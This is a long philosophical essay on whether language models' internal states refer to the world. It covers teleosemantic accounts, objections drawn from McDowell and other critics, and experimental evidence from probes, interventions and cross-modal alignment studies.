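Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire. Many theories of representation start from this kind of relation, but they need something more, because every effect carries information about its cause. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu 2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks they have content.

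Information alone also can't explain how a state could misrepresent something. Flies usually set off a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state meant whatever sets it off, it would mean "fly or bee", and a frog that shot out its tongue at a bee would have made no mistake.

Teleosemantics explains error by appealing to biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart still has this function but fails to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that defenders of these theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Frogs that detected flies ate better and left more offspring. The internal state that flies trigger in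 frogs exists today because it carried information about flies, so carrying that information is its function. When a bee triggers the state, it represents a fly where there is none.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly set two conditions for a state to be referentially grounded in some feature of the world:

1. The state carries information about the feature, because causes connect the two, perhaps through a long chain.
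2. Selection or learning kept the state because it carried this information, which gives it the function of doing so.

They add that the system must use the information, as the frog does when it strikes.

Frogs will also snap at small pellets. Whether this is a mistake depends on the state's function. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things in ponds were mostly flies, so one could equally say that selection favoured detecting small dark moving things, in which case snapping at the pellet is not a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it misguided to demand that a theory of content settle every such question, because they treat these theories as scientific explanations. That may be good enough for frogs, but it is less satisfactory for a language model, whose states might have the function of representing either how things are or what people say about them.

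### From predicting text to getting answers right

A language model easily meets the first condition, because people who had dealings with the world wrote its training texts. The second is harder to meet. Patrick Butlin objected that a model that only predicts text performs only linguistic tasks, so its states can't represent the concrete things that language describes. If training keeps a state because it helps predict the word "rain", the state's function seems to be to carry information about words. Butlin thought chatbots were better candidates, since they may perform tasks that concern the world.

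Coelho Mollo and Millière build their main argument on a similar contrast. They accept that a model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and that its success at this doesn't depend on the state of the world. But training can also give it *ultimate* functions, which it serves by producing tokens. In post-training, people may rank one answer above another because it is more accurate, and accuracy depends on the world. So if an internal state survives this process because it helped the model give accurate answers, its function has a standard of success outside language. Helpfulness also depends on the world, since advice about a leaking pipe is helpful only if it stops the leak.

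The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has content, when base models are already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since a frog's fly detector has content but isn't impressive.

They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a flood than there are floods, so a network that keeps track of the flood can predict many different sentences more efficiently than one that memorises them. Their best evidence comes from a small model that was trained on transcripts of the board game Othello and whose internal states keep track of the board. They expect the argument to work only in limited domains. Inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens because its developers first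 trained it to do so would be what Millière and Buckner call a *redescription fallacy*, since training objectives shape a system without fully describing what it ends up doing.

Someone paid to guess what tomorrow's newspaper will say about the weather might well study the clouds. Her cloud-watching would then have the function of tracking clouds, even though she is paid only for matching the newspaper. This makes the argument from prediction plausible. But if the newspaper regularly got the weather wrong, she would earn more by learning its mistakes. Whenever what people write differs from what is true, training a system to predict text rewards it for matching what they write, so this part of Butlin's objection still stands.

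### A state that tracks capital cities

Suppose a base model has two internal features that affect how it answers the question "Is this city the capital of its country?" The first is high for the names of famous cities. The second is high for names that often appear near words like "parliament" and "embassy". Developers then train the model on questions with checked answers:

| City | "Fame" feature suggests | "Parliament" feature suggests | Correct answer |
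|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes | yes |
| Tokyo | yes | yes | yes |
| Sydney | yes | no | no |
| Istanbul | yes | no | no |
| Canberra | no | yes | yes |
| Ankara | no | yes | yes |

The fame feature gives the correct answer for two of the six cities, and the parliament feature does so for all six. Training therefore strengthens the parliament feature's influence on the answer and weakens the fame feature's. The parliament feature keeps its influence because it carries information about which cities are capitals, so on the teleosemantic account its function is now to indicate that a city is a capital.

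Someone then asks about Dar es Salaam, which is Tanzania's largest city and has many embassies, but is not the capital, Dodoma. The parliament feature activates strongly and so misrepresents Dar es Salaam as a capital. It is still responding to words like "embassy", but it is failing to do what training kept it for. The feature would still be wrong even if some other feature outweighed it and the model gave the right answer.

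A history of this kind could also determine what a model's states represent when their structure matches more than one thing. In the example of the four villages, the spacing of the vectors matched both the distances along the road and the heights above the river. If training had kept that spacing because it produced correct answers about the length of journeys, the function of the spacing would be to carry information about road distance. The match with the heights would be a side effect, just as the noise a heart makes is a side effect of pumping blood.

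But suppose the developers took their answers from an atlas printed before Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991. Training then rewards the model for saying that Lagos is the capital. The parliament feature is wrong about Lagos if its function is to indicate capitals, in which case training has reinforced the error, but it is right if its function is to indicate what the atlas lists as a capital. The frog that snaps at a pellet raises the same question about which function an internal state has.

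A good reason to prefer the first description is that the feature developed from ordinary text, before the developers opened the atlas, and agreed with the atlas about nearly every city because both depended on which cities were capitals. That shared dependence explains why the feature was useful. But this reason is weaker when the answers rewarded in training are less accurate. If human raters regularly prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, some states will survive because they track what raters like, largely regardless of accuracy. Post-training therefore probably produces a mixture of functions, and developers can't settle which state has which function just by intending to reward the truth. Automatic checks on programs and calculations leave less room for doubt, since a rater's taste doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests.

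### Duplicates without a history

Because functions depend on history, two identical models can differ in what their states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model. They say that although it would write the same sentences as the trained model, its states would represent nothing, because nothing in its past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Brief further training would begin to give it functions.

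In a second case, a base model with no post-training happens to end up with the same parameters as a post-trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the base model has any content that prediction alone can provide, but lacks the content that the other model gained from post-training.

Many people find such results hard to accept. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, notes that the dependence on history has been severely criticized and that some philosophers have responded by defining functions without it, though he argues that all these alternatives face a dilemma. The results are easier to accept if one remembers that they concern what the states are about, not what the model can do. Søgaard's objection, in which post-training leaves a base model's parameters unchanged, also seems less serious on this view. If training would have changed a state for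 producing false answers, and left it unchanged because its answers were true, that is arguably a kind of selection too.

### Whose function is it?

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a thermostat's controller that engineers tune until it keeps a room at the right temperature, since in both cases people judge what counts as success. Cojocariu develops a similar worry in more detail. The world itself trained the frog, because a frog that missed flies went hungry. A language model is trained to produce text that satisfies people. When they mark an answer down for being false, they apply a standard that comes from their own dealings with the world, but the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the connection with the world belongs to the raters and that the model only borrows it.

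The trainers choose the standard, but it doesn't follow that the function is theirs. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, but the ability to spot a straying sheep is still the dog's, and the dog is wrong if it chases a bush. The learner doesn't need to have anything at stake either. A child who learns the capitals of Africa from a teacher who has never been there risks nothing worse than a low mark, and her beliefs are still about the cities. Cojocariu would answer that the dog and the child already had contact with the world through their bodies. That is a real difference, but it is a separate objection from the one about who sets the standard.

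Borrowing a standard also differs from having derived meaning the way a book does. If a trained state has a function, training gave it that function, and the state would keep it even if everyone involved died and nobody read the model's output again. Kryszak's controller is a harder case. If engineers kept one of its states because it tracked the temperature, teleosemantics seems to imply that this state represents the temperature. Defenders of teleosemantics can accept this, since they don't claim that such a state involves any understanding, but it shows that their claim about representation is weak.

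Cojocariu also objects that a model's states can derive from the world without putting the model in contact with it. A fly controls the frog's detector at the moment of detection, whereas fires affected a language model only through what people wrote about them. He imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars, where there is no air to breathe outside. They soon use the word "outside" differently, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

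The Martian model would be dangerously out of date, but being out of date is a way of being wrong about something. A woman who left Nigeria in 1990 and has heard no news since may still believe that Lagos is the capital. Her belief is still about Nigeria, and false, even though nothing there now controls it. If content required the kind of contact the frog has with the fly, people could have no beliefs about the past or distant places.

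Cojocariu also compares a model's states to an AI-generated picture of a cat, which matches cats in general but has had no contact with any particular cat. The comparison doesn't fit his own account, since he grants that a real causal chain runs from fires to the model. He thinks the model lacks an organism's felt encounter with things, which in his view exists before language and doesn't involve representational content. If grounding requires that encounter, a text-trained model is plainly ungrounded. But Coelho Mollo and Millière were asking a different question, whether the model's states have content.

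### Paris and its profile

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Rhee (2026) accepts that vectors can have a derivative kind of reference but thinks it is too simple to say that a word "hooks onto" a thing, as if a line ran from "Paris" to Paris. One speaker hears the name and remembers a childhood trip, while another thinks of the Louvre. We can't inspect these private associations, so we judge whether other people are talking about Paris by how they use the word. For example, they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and they accept correction if they call the French city the capital of Germany. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a *referential profile*. Training turns the traces that these profiles leave in language into numerical relations, and the surrounding text then brings out the relevant part of the profile.

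This fills a gap in the teleosemantic account, which explains little about how a network distinguishes the two Parises. But a profile can't replace the two conditions, because a set of abilities with words could fit more than one thing, as the vectors in the village example did. Rhee relies on human dealings with Paris to make the profile one of Paris. It would be more natural to combine the views and say that training gives a function to a pattern spread across many of the model's vectors.

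In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open which part of a system has content. When a model works with a search engine, an external memory and other programs, the content might belong to the base model, to one component or to the whole arrangement over time. They also suggest that a model's contents may be partly alien, because training rewards it for tracking whatever helps with the task, which need not match any human concept. In the capitals example, the useful feature might track something like "place where foreign governments rent offices", for which English has no word. The model's word "capital" could then inherit its ordinary reference from human speakers, while the state that produces the word represents something slightly different.

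### Functions and reasons

McDowell would probably see teleosemantics as bald naturalism, the attempt to recast talk of meaning in scientific terms. Functions do provide a standard, since a heart ought to pump, but a failing heart has no reason to pump better and isn't mistaken about anything. A state with the function of carrying information can be wrong about something, such as whether Lagos is the capital of Nigeria. McDowell could still say that the fact that Lagos isn't the capital never gives the model a reason to revise that state. A theorist can use the model's training history to classify the state as an error, but the model has no access to that history. Even if natural selection had shaped McDowell's wax tablet so that its dents matched whatever pressed on it, the dents would not be thoughts about those objects.

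Wolfgang Stegemann makes a related complaint in another comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. He writes that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more complicated causes changes nothing in principle. This is less persuasive than McDowell's argument because Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that correlation isn't enough, which is why they have a second condition. They also don't claim that models understand anything.

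A naturalist can use the frog to answer McDowell, who holds that the world can make a thinker's states correct or incorrect only by giving her reasons. Frogs have no reasons, but when a bee sets off the frog's detector, the detector misrepresents what is there. Nothing about actual bishops can make a chess move wrong in this way, so the frog's states are not moves in a self-contained game. Unlike Davidson, the naturalist doesn't need an interpreter to say what the states are about, because that depends on what selection favoured in the past.

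McDowell can respond by denying that the detector is wrong in the same sense as a judgement. Some critics of teleosemantics who don't share his views would agree with him about the frog. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the Hard Problem of Content*, quote a claim by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin that basic minds target things in the world without representing them in a way that involves content. On this view, selection explains what the frog's state is aimed at, but not how the state could represent that something is so. The naturalist will ask what is missing, given that the state can go wrong when there is no fly. If McDowell answers that reasons are missing, he assumes the premise that the frog example was supposed to refute.

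The naturalist's account is harder to extend from the frog to a thinker. The naturalist could try to explain reasons by functions as well. Suppose a system reads a report that Abuja is the capital of Nigeria and stops representing Lagos as the capital, and that training kept this process because it replaces false representations with true ones. The naturalist could then say that the report was the system's reason for the change. McDowell would say that this describes a mechanism whose results a reasonable person would approve of, but leaves out anyone who sees that the report counts against the old belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't try to settle this. They compare a model's states to edge-detecting cells in a mammal's visual cortex, which represent edges without knowing or understanding anything about them.

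## What experiments on text-trained models show about the match with the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account applies to a language model only if some of its internal states carry information about the world and the model uses that information. Researchers can test for both by examining the internal states of trained models. They began with small models and simple subjects, such as colour words and board games, and by 2026 they were comparing large language models with systems trained only on pictures.

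The rival positions differ in how much they predict about the results. Piantadosi and Hill expect text to be enough for a model to recover most of the relations among human concepts, such as the fact that orange is closer to red than to blue. Bender and Koller give no reason to expect this, since they think a learner with access only to form can't learn meaning. Harnad thinks text leaves out what the senses supply, but he has also guessed that the pattern of what people write resembles the world, so his theory could accommodate either result. Mandelkern and Linzen predict nothing about a model's internal states, because on their view a word can refer through its history whatever its user's states are.

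### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a feature off a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. The best-known example concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and capture each other's discs by outflanking them. In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They did not give it the rules or a description of the board. Yildirim and Paul (2023) explain in *From task structures to world models* that the training data came from more than a million games that a program had played by choosing legal moves at random.

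Othello-GPT learned to propose legal moves. To find out whether it kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe in roughly these steps:

1. They ran games through the model and recorded its activations.
2. They worked out from the rules which squares were black, white or empty at each point.
3. They trained the probe on the activations, giving it these correct answers.
4. They tested it on games that they had kept out of its training.

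*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) reports that the probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares. Researchers later found that even a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, could recover the board.

This shows that the activations carry information about the board. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, or even that the model rather than the probe computed the position. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might preserve only the list of moves. A probe that had learned the rules of Othello during its own training could then have computed the board from that list.

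An *intervention* tests whether a model uses the information found in its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein give a simplified example in which one number in the activations is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. A researcher changes the 1 to −1, leaves the list of moves unchanged, and checks the model's next prediction. If the model uses that number to track the square, it should now predict moves that would be legal with a white disc there. Li and colleagues made edits like this, and the predictions changed to fit the altered board.

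An accurate probe shows that a model's internal state carries certain information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a detective could tell from a waiter's wet shoes that it is raining outside, even if the waiter has been too busy to notice. Changing the shoes for dry ones wouldn't alter what the waiter tells customers about the weather. Only an intervention, which changes the state the probe found, can show whether the model's output depends on it.

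Millière and Buckner describe a further test of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Researchers can check whether a probe reads "plural" from the activations at that point. If it does, they can shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether the model then produces a singular verb. If it does, that would be evidence that the model made the error because one of its states misrepresented the subject. The test alone can't establish that the state can misrepresent anything, since researchers need a theory of content, such as teleosemantics, to say what would count as misrepresentation.

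Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The list of moves and the rules together determine the whole board, so the model could recover all of it from its input. Most text does not determine the facts it describes. For example, nobody can work out from the sentence "Lagos is the capital of Nigeria" alone whether it is true. Othello-GPT shows that predicting tokens can lead a network to track a hidden structure that explains them, so a text predictor can learn more than which tokens follow which. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can track facts that people sometimes report wrongly.

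### Colours, directions and places

For models trained on ordinary language, researchers started with colour, because psychologists already have a good map of how similar colours look to people. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) took pairs of colour words and compared the distance between the colours on that map with the distance between the words' vectors in a language model. The two sets of distances agreed more than chance would explain, but Yildirim and Paul put the correlation at only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They found this underwhelming, since the map has just three dimensions and people write about colour all the time. They expected larger models to do better.

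Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested larger models, including GPT-3, by putting a few examples from one part of the colour space, such as the reds, into the prompt and asking the model to name colours from the rest of the space. The models did better than chance. Patel and Pavlick ran a similar test with words for directions, using small grids laid out in text. Their method gives the model a few links between words and a domain outside ordinary text, and tests whether the relations it has already learned supply the others. This is the right experiment for testing the view that relations among words largely determine what they refer to, once a few words are linked to the world.

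Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. The probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places that were not in the probes' training data. Other probes estimated dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

The probe's success does not by itself show that the model has a map of the world, because Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe on coordinates they had already matched to each name. In the example of the four villages, the word vectors fitted distances along the road under one pairing of words with villages, and heights above the river under another. A probe trained on the first pairing would give each vector's position as a number of miles, and a probe trained on the second would multiply the position by ten and give the result in metres. Both would always be right, because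 in each case a researcher had supplied the pairing.

Real probes provide stronger evidence than these two. With thousands of places, a probe trained on a random pairing of names and coordinates would do badly on names it hadn't seen. Gurnee and Tegmark's success therefore shows that the model's states have a structure that fits the globe under the normal pairing of names with places. The researchers supplied that pairing, however, so the experiment doesn't show that anything in the model connects the name "Lagos" with the city.

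### Good predictions from an incoherent model

A model can also predict well without having a single internal map that a probe could find. Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT learned many separate rules for computing the board, rather than one consistent method. Each rule seems to cover certain situations, and some conflict with others, but together they give the right answer nearly every time.

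Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models were very good at producing valid routes, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it contained streets that couldn't exist. The models also did worse when a detour forced a change of route. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

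In 2023, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box all ten times. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. The two questions describe the same physical situation, so a model that answered by working out how the objects would behave should have given the same answer to both. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were.

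These failures are stronger evidence against the claim that a model's states match the structure of a domain than against the claim that they are about that domain. A visitor to New York may have a badly muddled mental map, with Broadway crossing streets it never meets, but she is still thinking about New York and getting it wrong. If matching structure is what makes her map a map of New York, a bad enough match should mean that it doesn't represent any place. Teleosemantics has less trouble here, since a state can have the function of tracking a street even if it tracks the street badly.

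### What text leaves out

If the senses contribute something to concepts that text can't replace, it should be easiest to detect in features such as smell and movement. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a text-only model and one with sensory input had the same conceptual representations, there would be little reason to think grounding matters for explaining human concepts. If the representations differed, data from people should eventually show which was the better model of the mind.

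*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing ratings from thousands of people. Some scales covered qualities such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Others covered the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it, or parts of the body, such as how far they experience it through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

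They then asked whether each model's ratings were less like an individual person's than one person's ratings were like another's. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model was less similar:

| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
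| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision. This supports the view that another source of information helps, but images can't explain the whole pattern. Gemini was trained on images but scored zero on the sensory scales, and GPT-4 did well even on some scales for bodily movement, which still pictures show only indirectly.

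One experiment suggests that text-based training can close much of the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave further training to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using people's ratings of words. They compared how similar each pair of words was in the model's ratings with how similar it was in people's. For English words, the correlation between the two rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A model trained on Dutch ratings instead reached 0.577 on English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but that model's match with people on movement also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345.

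The transfer from Dutch to English and from the senses to movement makes it unlikely that the model simply memorised ratings. Perhaps it had already picked up a good deal about smells and movements from text, and then learned from the ratings how to express this on a numerical scale. That explanation fits less well with the finding that the model's ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues trained it on similar information as questions and answers.

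Harnad could fairly reply that the model never smelled anything. It was given ratings by people who can smell, and learned to predict more of them. But this reply also weakens the original gap as evidence for his view, because both experiments measure how well a model predicts human ratings, and neither measures what its words refer to. A man born without a sense of smell might rate "rose" very differently from other people and still be talking about roses. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare models with people born blind, who learn from language most of what sighted people know about how animals look and differ from them mainly about colour. On their view, text contains the relations among words, and perception has to supply what those relations leave out. The experiments fit this division quite well, as long as we don't assume that what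 perception adds is reference.

### Do text and image models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks move towards the same representation of reality as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. On this hypothesis, text and pictures are like different shadows of one world, and good enough networks would recover that world from either.

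Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model placed closest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its own caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. The count was higher for stronger language models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more pictures. With 1,024 pairs, one language model and one image model shared 13.5 per cent of their neighbours, where chance would give about 1 per cent. With 15 million pairs, they shared 0.8 per cent. Two language models, or two image models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent in such large collections, so the fall isn't just due to the larger number of candidates.

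Koepke and colleagues explain the fall in agreement with the example of a car picture. In a small collection, its nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both are closer matches than before, but they are no longer the same item. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed steady. Text and image models therefore form similar broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved the match until they reached somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

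Some of the apparent convergence also came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several common measures give higher scores to larger networks even when there is no relationship to find. This is partly because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best result, which for two 40-layer networks is the best of 1,600 comparisons. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pictures and captions many times to measure what scores arose by chance. After the correction, the evidence that whole structures converge largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are near each other remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis is a claim of the strongest kind of agreement, while the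 evidence for it, overlap between neighbours, is one of the weakest kinds.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied networks that learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another. They proved that if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene, separately trained networks converge on the same representation, except that one may be rotated relative to the other. Predicting the next token amounts to the same kind of learning with poorly chosen pairs, since it relates parts of a single document. On the same texts, training on well-chosen pairs took 42 times fewer samples to reach the same match with vision.

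This explains why language models might converge with image models slowly and only in part. The theorem assumes that the training pairs are observations of a scene, so it doesn't explain what makes either representation about that scene.

### Moving a direction from text into vision

Neighbour counts, like probes, show a resemblance but not that anything depends on it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tried an intervention across models. For each word, they calculated the direction in which a small change to a model's activations would do most to make it produce that word. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned only from text, and for a model that answers questions about pictures. Using 1,446 words, they found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of directions.

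They then tested the rotation on words they hadn't used to find it. They subtracted the text model's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the other model's activations for a photograph of a dog. That model's output then described an elephant. When they used a picture of two dogs side by side and applied the change to only one half, the output named the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests.

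The model that answered the questions had learned from pictures and text together, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers trained without any text, only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Directions from language models still raised the score of the right category, but by about 23 per cent as much as the classifier's own direction did. About two-thirds of the increase also went to related categories, so a direction for one breed of dog partly raised the scores of dogs in general.

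This is stronger evidence than a neighbour count, because the direction taken from text changes what the image classifier does. But Murphy and Brostow found the rotation by specifying which word went with which category, so, like a trained probe, it depended on a pairing that researchers supplied. Also, although the classifiers had no text, people had chosen their 1,000 categories from those they have words for. When Murphy and Brostow tried image models trained without such categories, this kind of alignment did not appear. Some of the match may therefore come from the way people divide up the world rather than from the world itself.

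### Matching without any pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked with *embedding models*, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar passages. Two such models may give the same passage completely different vectors. Jha and colleagues wanted to translate one model's vectors into another's without any paired examples, in which both models have encoded the same passage.

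They trained a translating network on each model's vectors for a million passages, with no passage in both sets. They trained a second network to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learned to produce vectors that the second network classified as real. With this training alone, the translator could give a passage about football a realistic vector for a passage about tax. So they also required that a vector translated there and back return to its starting point, and that passages close together before translation stay close together after it.

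Jha and colleagues tested the translator by translating a passage's vector from one model and finding which of 8,192 vectors from the other model was nearest to the result. The nearest vector was the one for the same passage between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models. With hospital records, which were unlike the training passages, the results varied far more, and for one pair of models the figure was only 1 per cent. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

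Shape alone can reveal which vector in one model corresponds to which in another. This is impressive, but both models are models of text. Researchers have also matched words with pictures without using paired examples. Koepke and colleagues note, however, that these studies used restricted sets of categories and that their results don't extend to realistic collections of images and text.

According to Xie and Alanwar, Søgaard argues that a model can probably learn reference from raw text, because the statistical patterns among words are stable across languages and between language and other sources such as vision. One way to spell this out is that the pattern of relations among "horse", "saddle", "cow" and thousands of other words resembles the pattern among the states of a system that sees horses, saddles and cows. If the resemblance is close enough, the two patterns line up in only one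 way. The text then already determines that "horse" goes with the states that horses cause, without anyone having to point at a horse.

So far the resemblance seems close enough to distinguish broad categories but not fine ones. We might be able to use it to match "car" to cars rather than cows, but we would be less likely to match "elm" to elms rather than beeches. Better models could improve on this, and Søgaard could add that many people can't tell elms from beeches either.

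A more serious problem is that the argument starts with two structures and a decision to compare them. Suppose a novelist draws a street plan for an imaginary town, and by coincidence it fits the streets of a real town in Peru that she has never heard of. Someone with both plans could line them up without any help. Her drawing still wouldn't be a plan of the Peruvian town, and if she put the bakery on a different corner from the real one, she wouldn't have made a mistake about Peru.

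Søgaard can answer that a language model's match with the world is no coincidence, because the pattern in the text comes from people who had seen horses. This is true, and it distinguishes the model from the novelist. But then the match counts because of the pattern's history, as defenders of inheritance and teleosemantics also hold. He could also say that the system with a camera is connected to horses, and that lining up with its states is as good as lining up with horses. But then the camera provides the connection, and a text model that nobody has ever lined up with that system isn't connected to horses.

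Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related objection to Huh and colleagues. Two image models might each have a state that usually responds to dogs and sometimes, in bad light, to horses. The two states would match perfectly, but the match wouldn't settle whether responding to a horse is a mistake. The same problem came up with the frog and the bee. Landau and Keren recommend looking at what a state does for the system that uses it and how it contributes to success or failure. Millière and Buckner have a similar requirement for structures that resemble something in the world. Such resemblances are everywhere, so a resemblance gives a state content only if the system's success depends on it.

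### What the results do for each position

This research most supports Piantadosi and Hill, who left open whether a model could learn the relations among human concepts from text. So far, models have learned many of them, though less reliably for fine distinctions and for what people smell, touch and do. The research somewhat weakens Bender and Koller's position. They can still define meaning so that a system trained on form doesn't have it, but it is now hard to maintain that such a system learns only about form.

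For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the interventions matter more than any of the similarity measurements, because the interventions show models using information as the account requires. But they don't show why a state persisted through training. To learn that, researchers would have to track the state during training and test whether it persisted because it helped the model get things right. Even a high similarity score at the end of training can't show this. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept any of these results.

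These experiments don't answer McDowell's objection. Probes measure correlation and interventions measure causation, and he never denied that the world could be correlated with a thinker's states or cause them. When researchers edit Othello-GPT's state for a square, its next move fits the new position, much as a person's conclusion fits her premises. But this is a connection between the model's own states, and the coherentism McDowell criticizes already includes connections of that kind. An edit that changes the state for a square to white gives the model no reason to treat the square as white, and the list of moves still in its input counts against doing so.

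The same experiment on a person would be no more informative. If a surgeon made a man believe it was raining by stimulating his brain, she would learn which cells the belief depends on, but not whether he had ever looked out of a window and had a reason to think so.

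## Whether seeing, acting and revising supply the constraint McDowell asks for

Many current models can take input from a camera. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes systems that process images as well as text, write and run code, search the web, and use the results to choose their next step. Such a system consists of a language model and a *harness*, ordinary computer code that repeatedly calls the model, passes its commands to other programs and returns the results, without a person in between. Some models also control robots. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2023) calls models with such additions *extended* language models, and thinks they have elements of the sensory and bodily grounding that text-only models lack.

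Cameras and robot bodies could meet much of Harnad's demand for a sensory connection, but not yet his full test, which only a robot with all our abilities could pass. A search engine does not help meet that demand, because it only returns more symbols.

McDowell would sort the additions differently, by whether they give the system reasons for its judgements. Having an input channel, such as a camera, is not enough, since the dented wax tablet had one too. If camera input can serve as a reason, a search result might do as well as a picture.

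### What McDowell would ask of a machine

McDowell developed his account for human beings, and applying it to machines means reconstructing what he would require of them. His account of judgement suggests four requirements:

1. The system's input has conceptual content, so that it presents things as being a certain way.
2. The system can accept or reject what the input presents.
3. It has a standing readiness to revise its beliefs, and also the concepts and standards it uses.
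4. Its training has initiated it into a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

In Münster, McDowell explained conceptual content with an analogy from the philosopher Peter Geach, who compared judging with asserting. "The cube is red and the ball is blue" differs in meaning from "The cube is blue and the ball is red", although the words are the same. Concepts combine in a similar way in judgement and, McDowell thought, in experience too. A system with one detector for red and another for cubes would therefore not yet see that a cube is red, since a blue cube beside a red ball would set off both detectors.

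Philosophers disagree about whether McDowell still needs this requirement. Gersel, in *Separating McDowell's Two Myths of the Given*, discusses Tony Cheng's argument that McDowell's recent changes of mind should lead him to accept experience with non-conceptual content. Gersel thinks McDowell should instead deny that experiences have content at all. On either view, a camera image could matter to a thinker without having conceptual content, and the constraint McDowell asks for would depend more on the other requirements.

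The second requirement allows for cases like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a person sees the lines as unequal but declines to believe that they are. A machine would have to be able to register what a picture shows without automatically accepting it. If each new image overwrites what the system has stored, nothing in the system corresponds to making up one's mind.

The third requirement, revision, involves much more than correcting a single fact. McDowell held that thinkers are always obliged to be ready to revise their ways of thinking, and he rejected the idea that inquiry could ever end. He used the image of a sailor who has to repair his ship while afloat in it.

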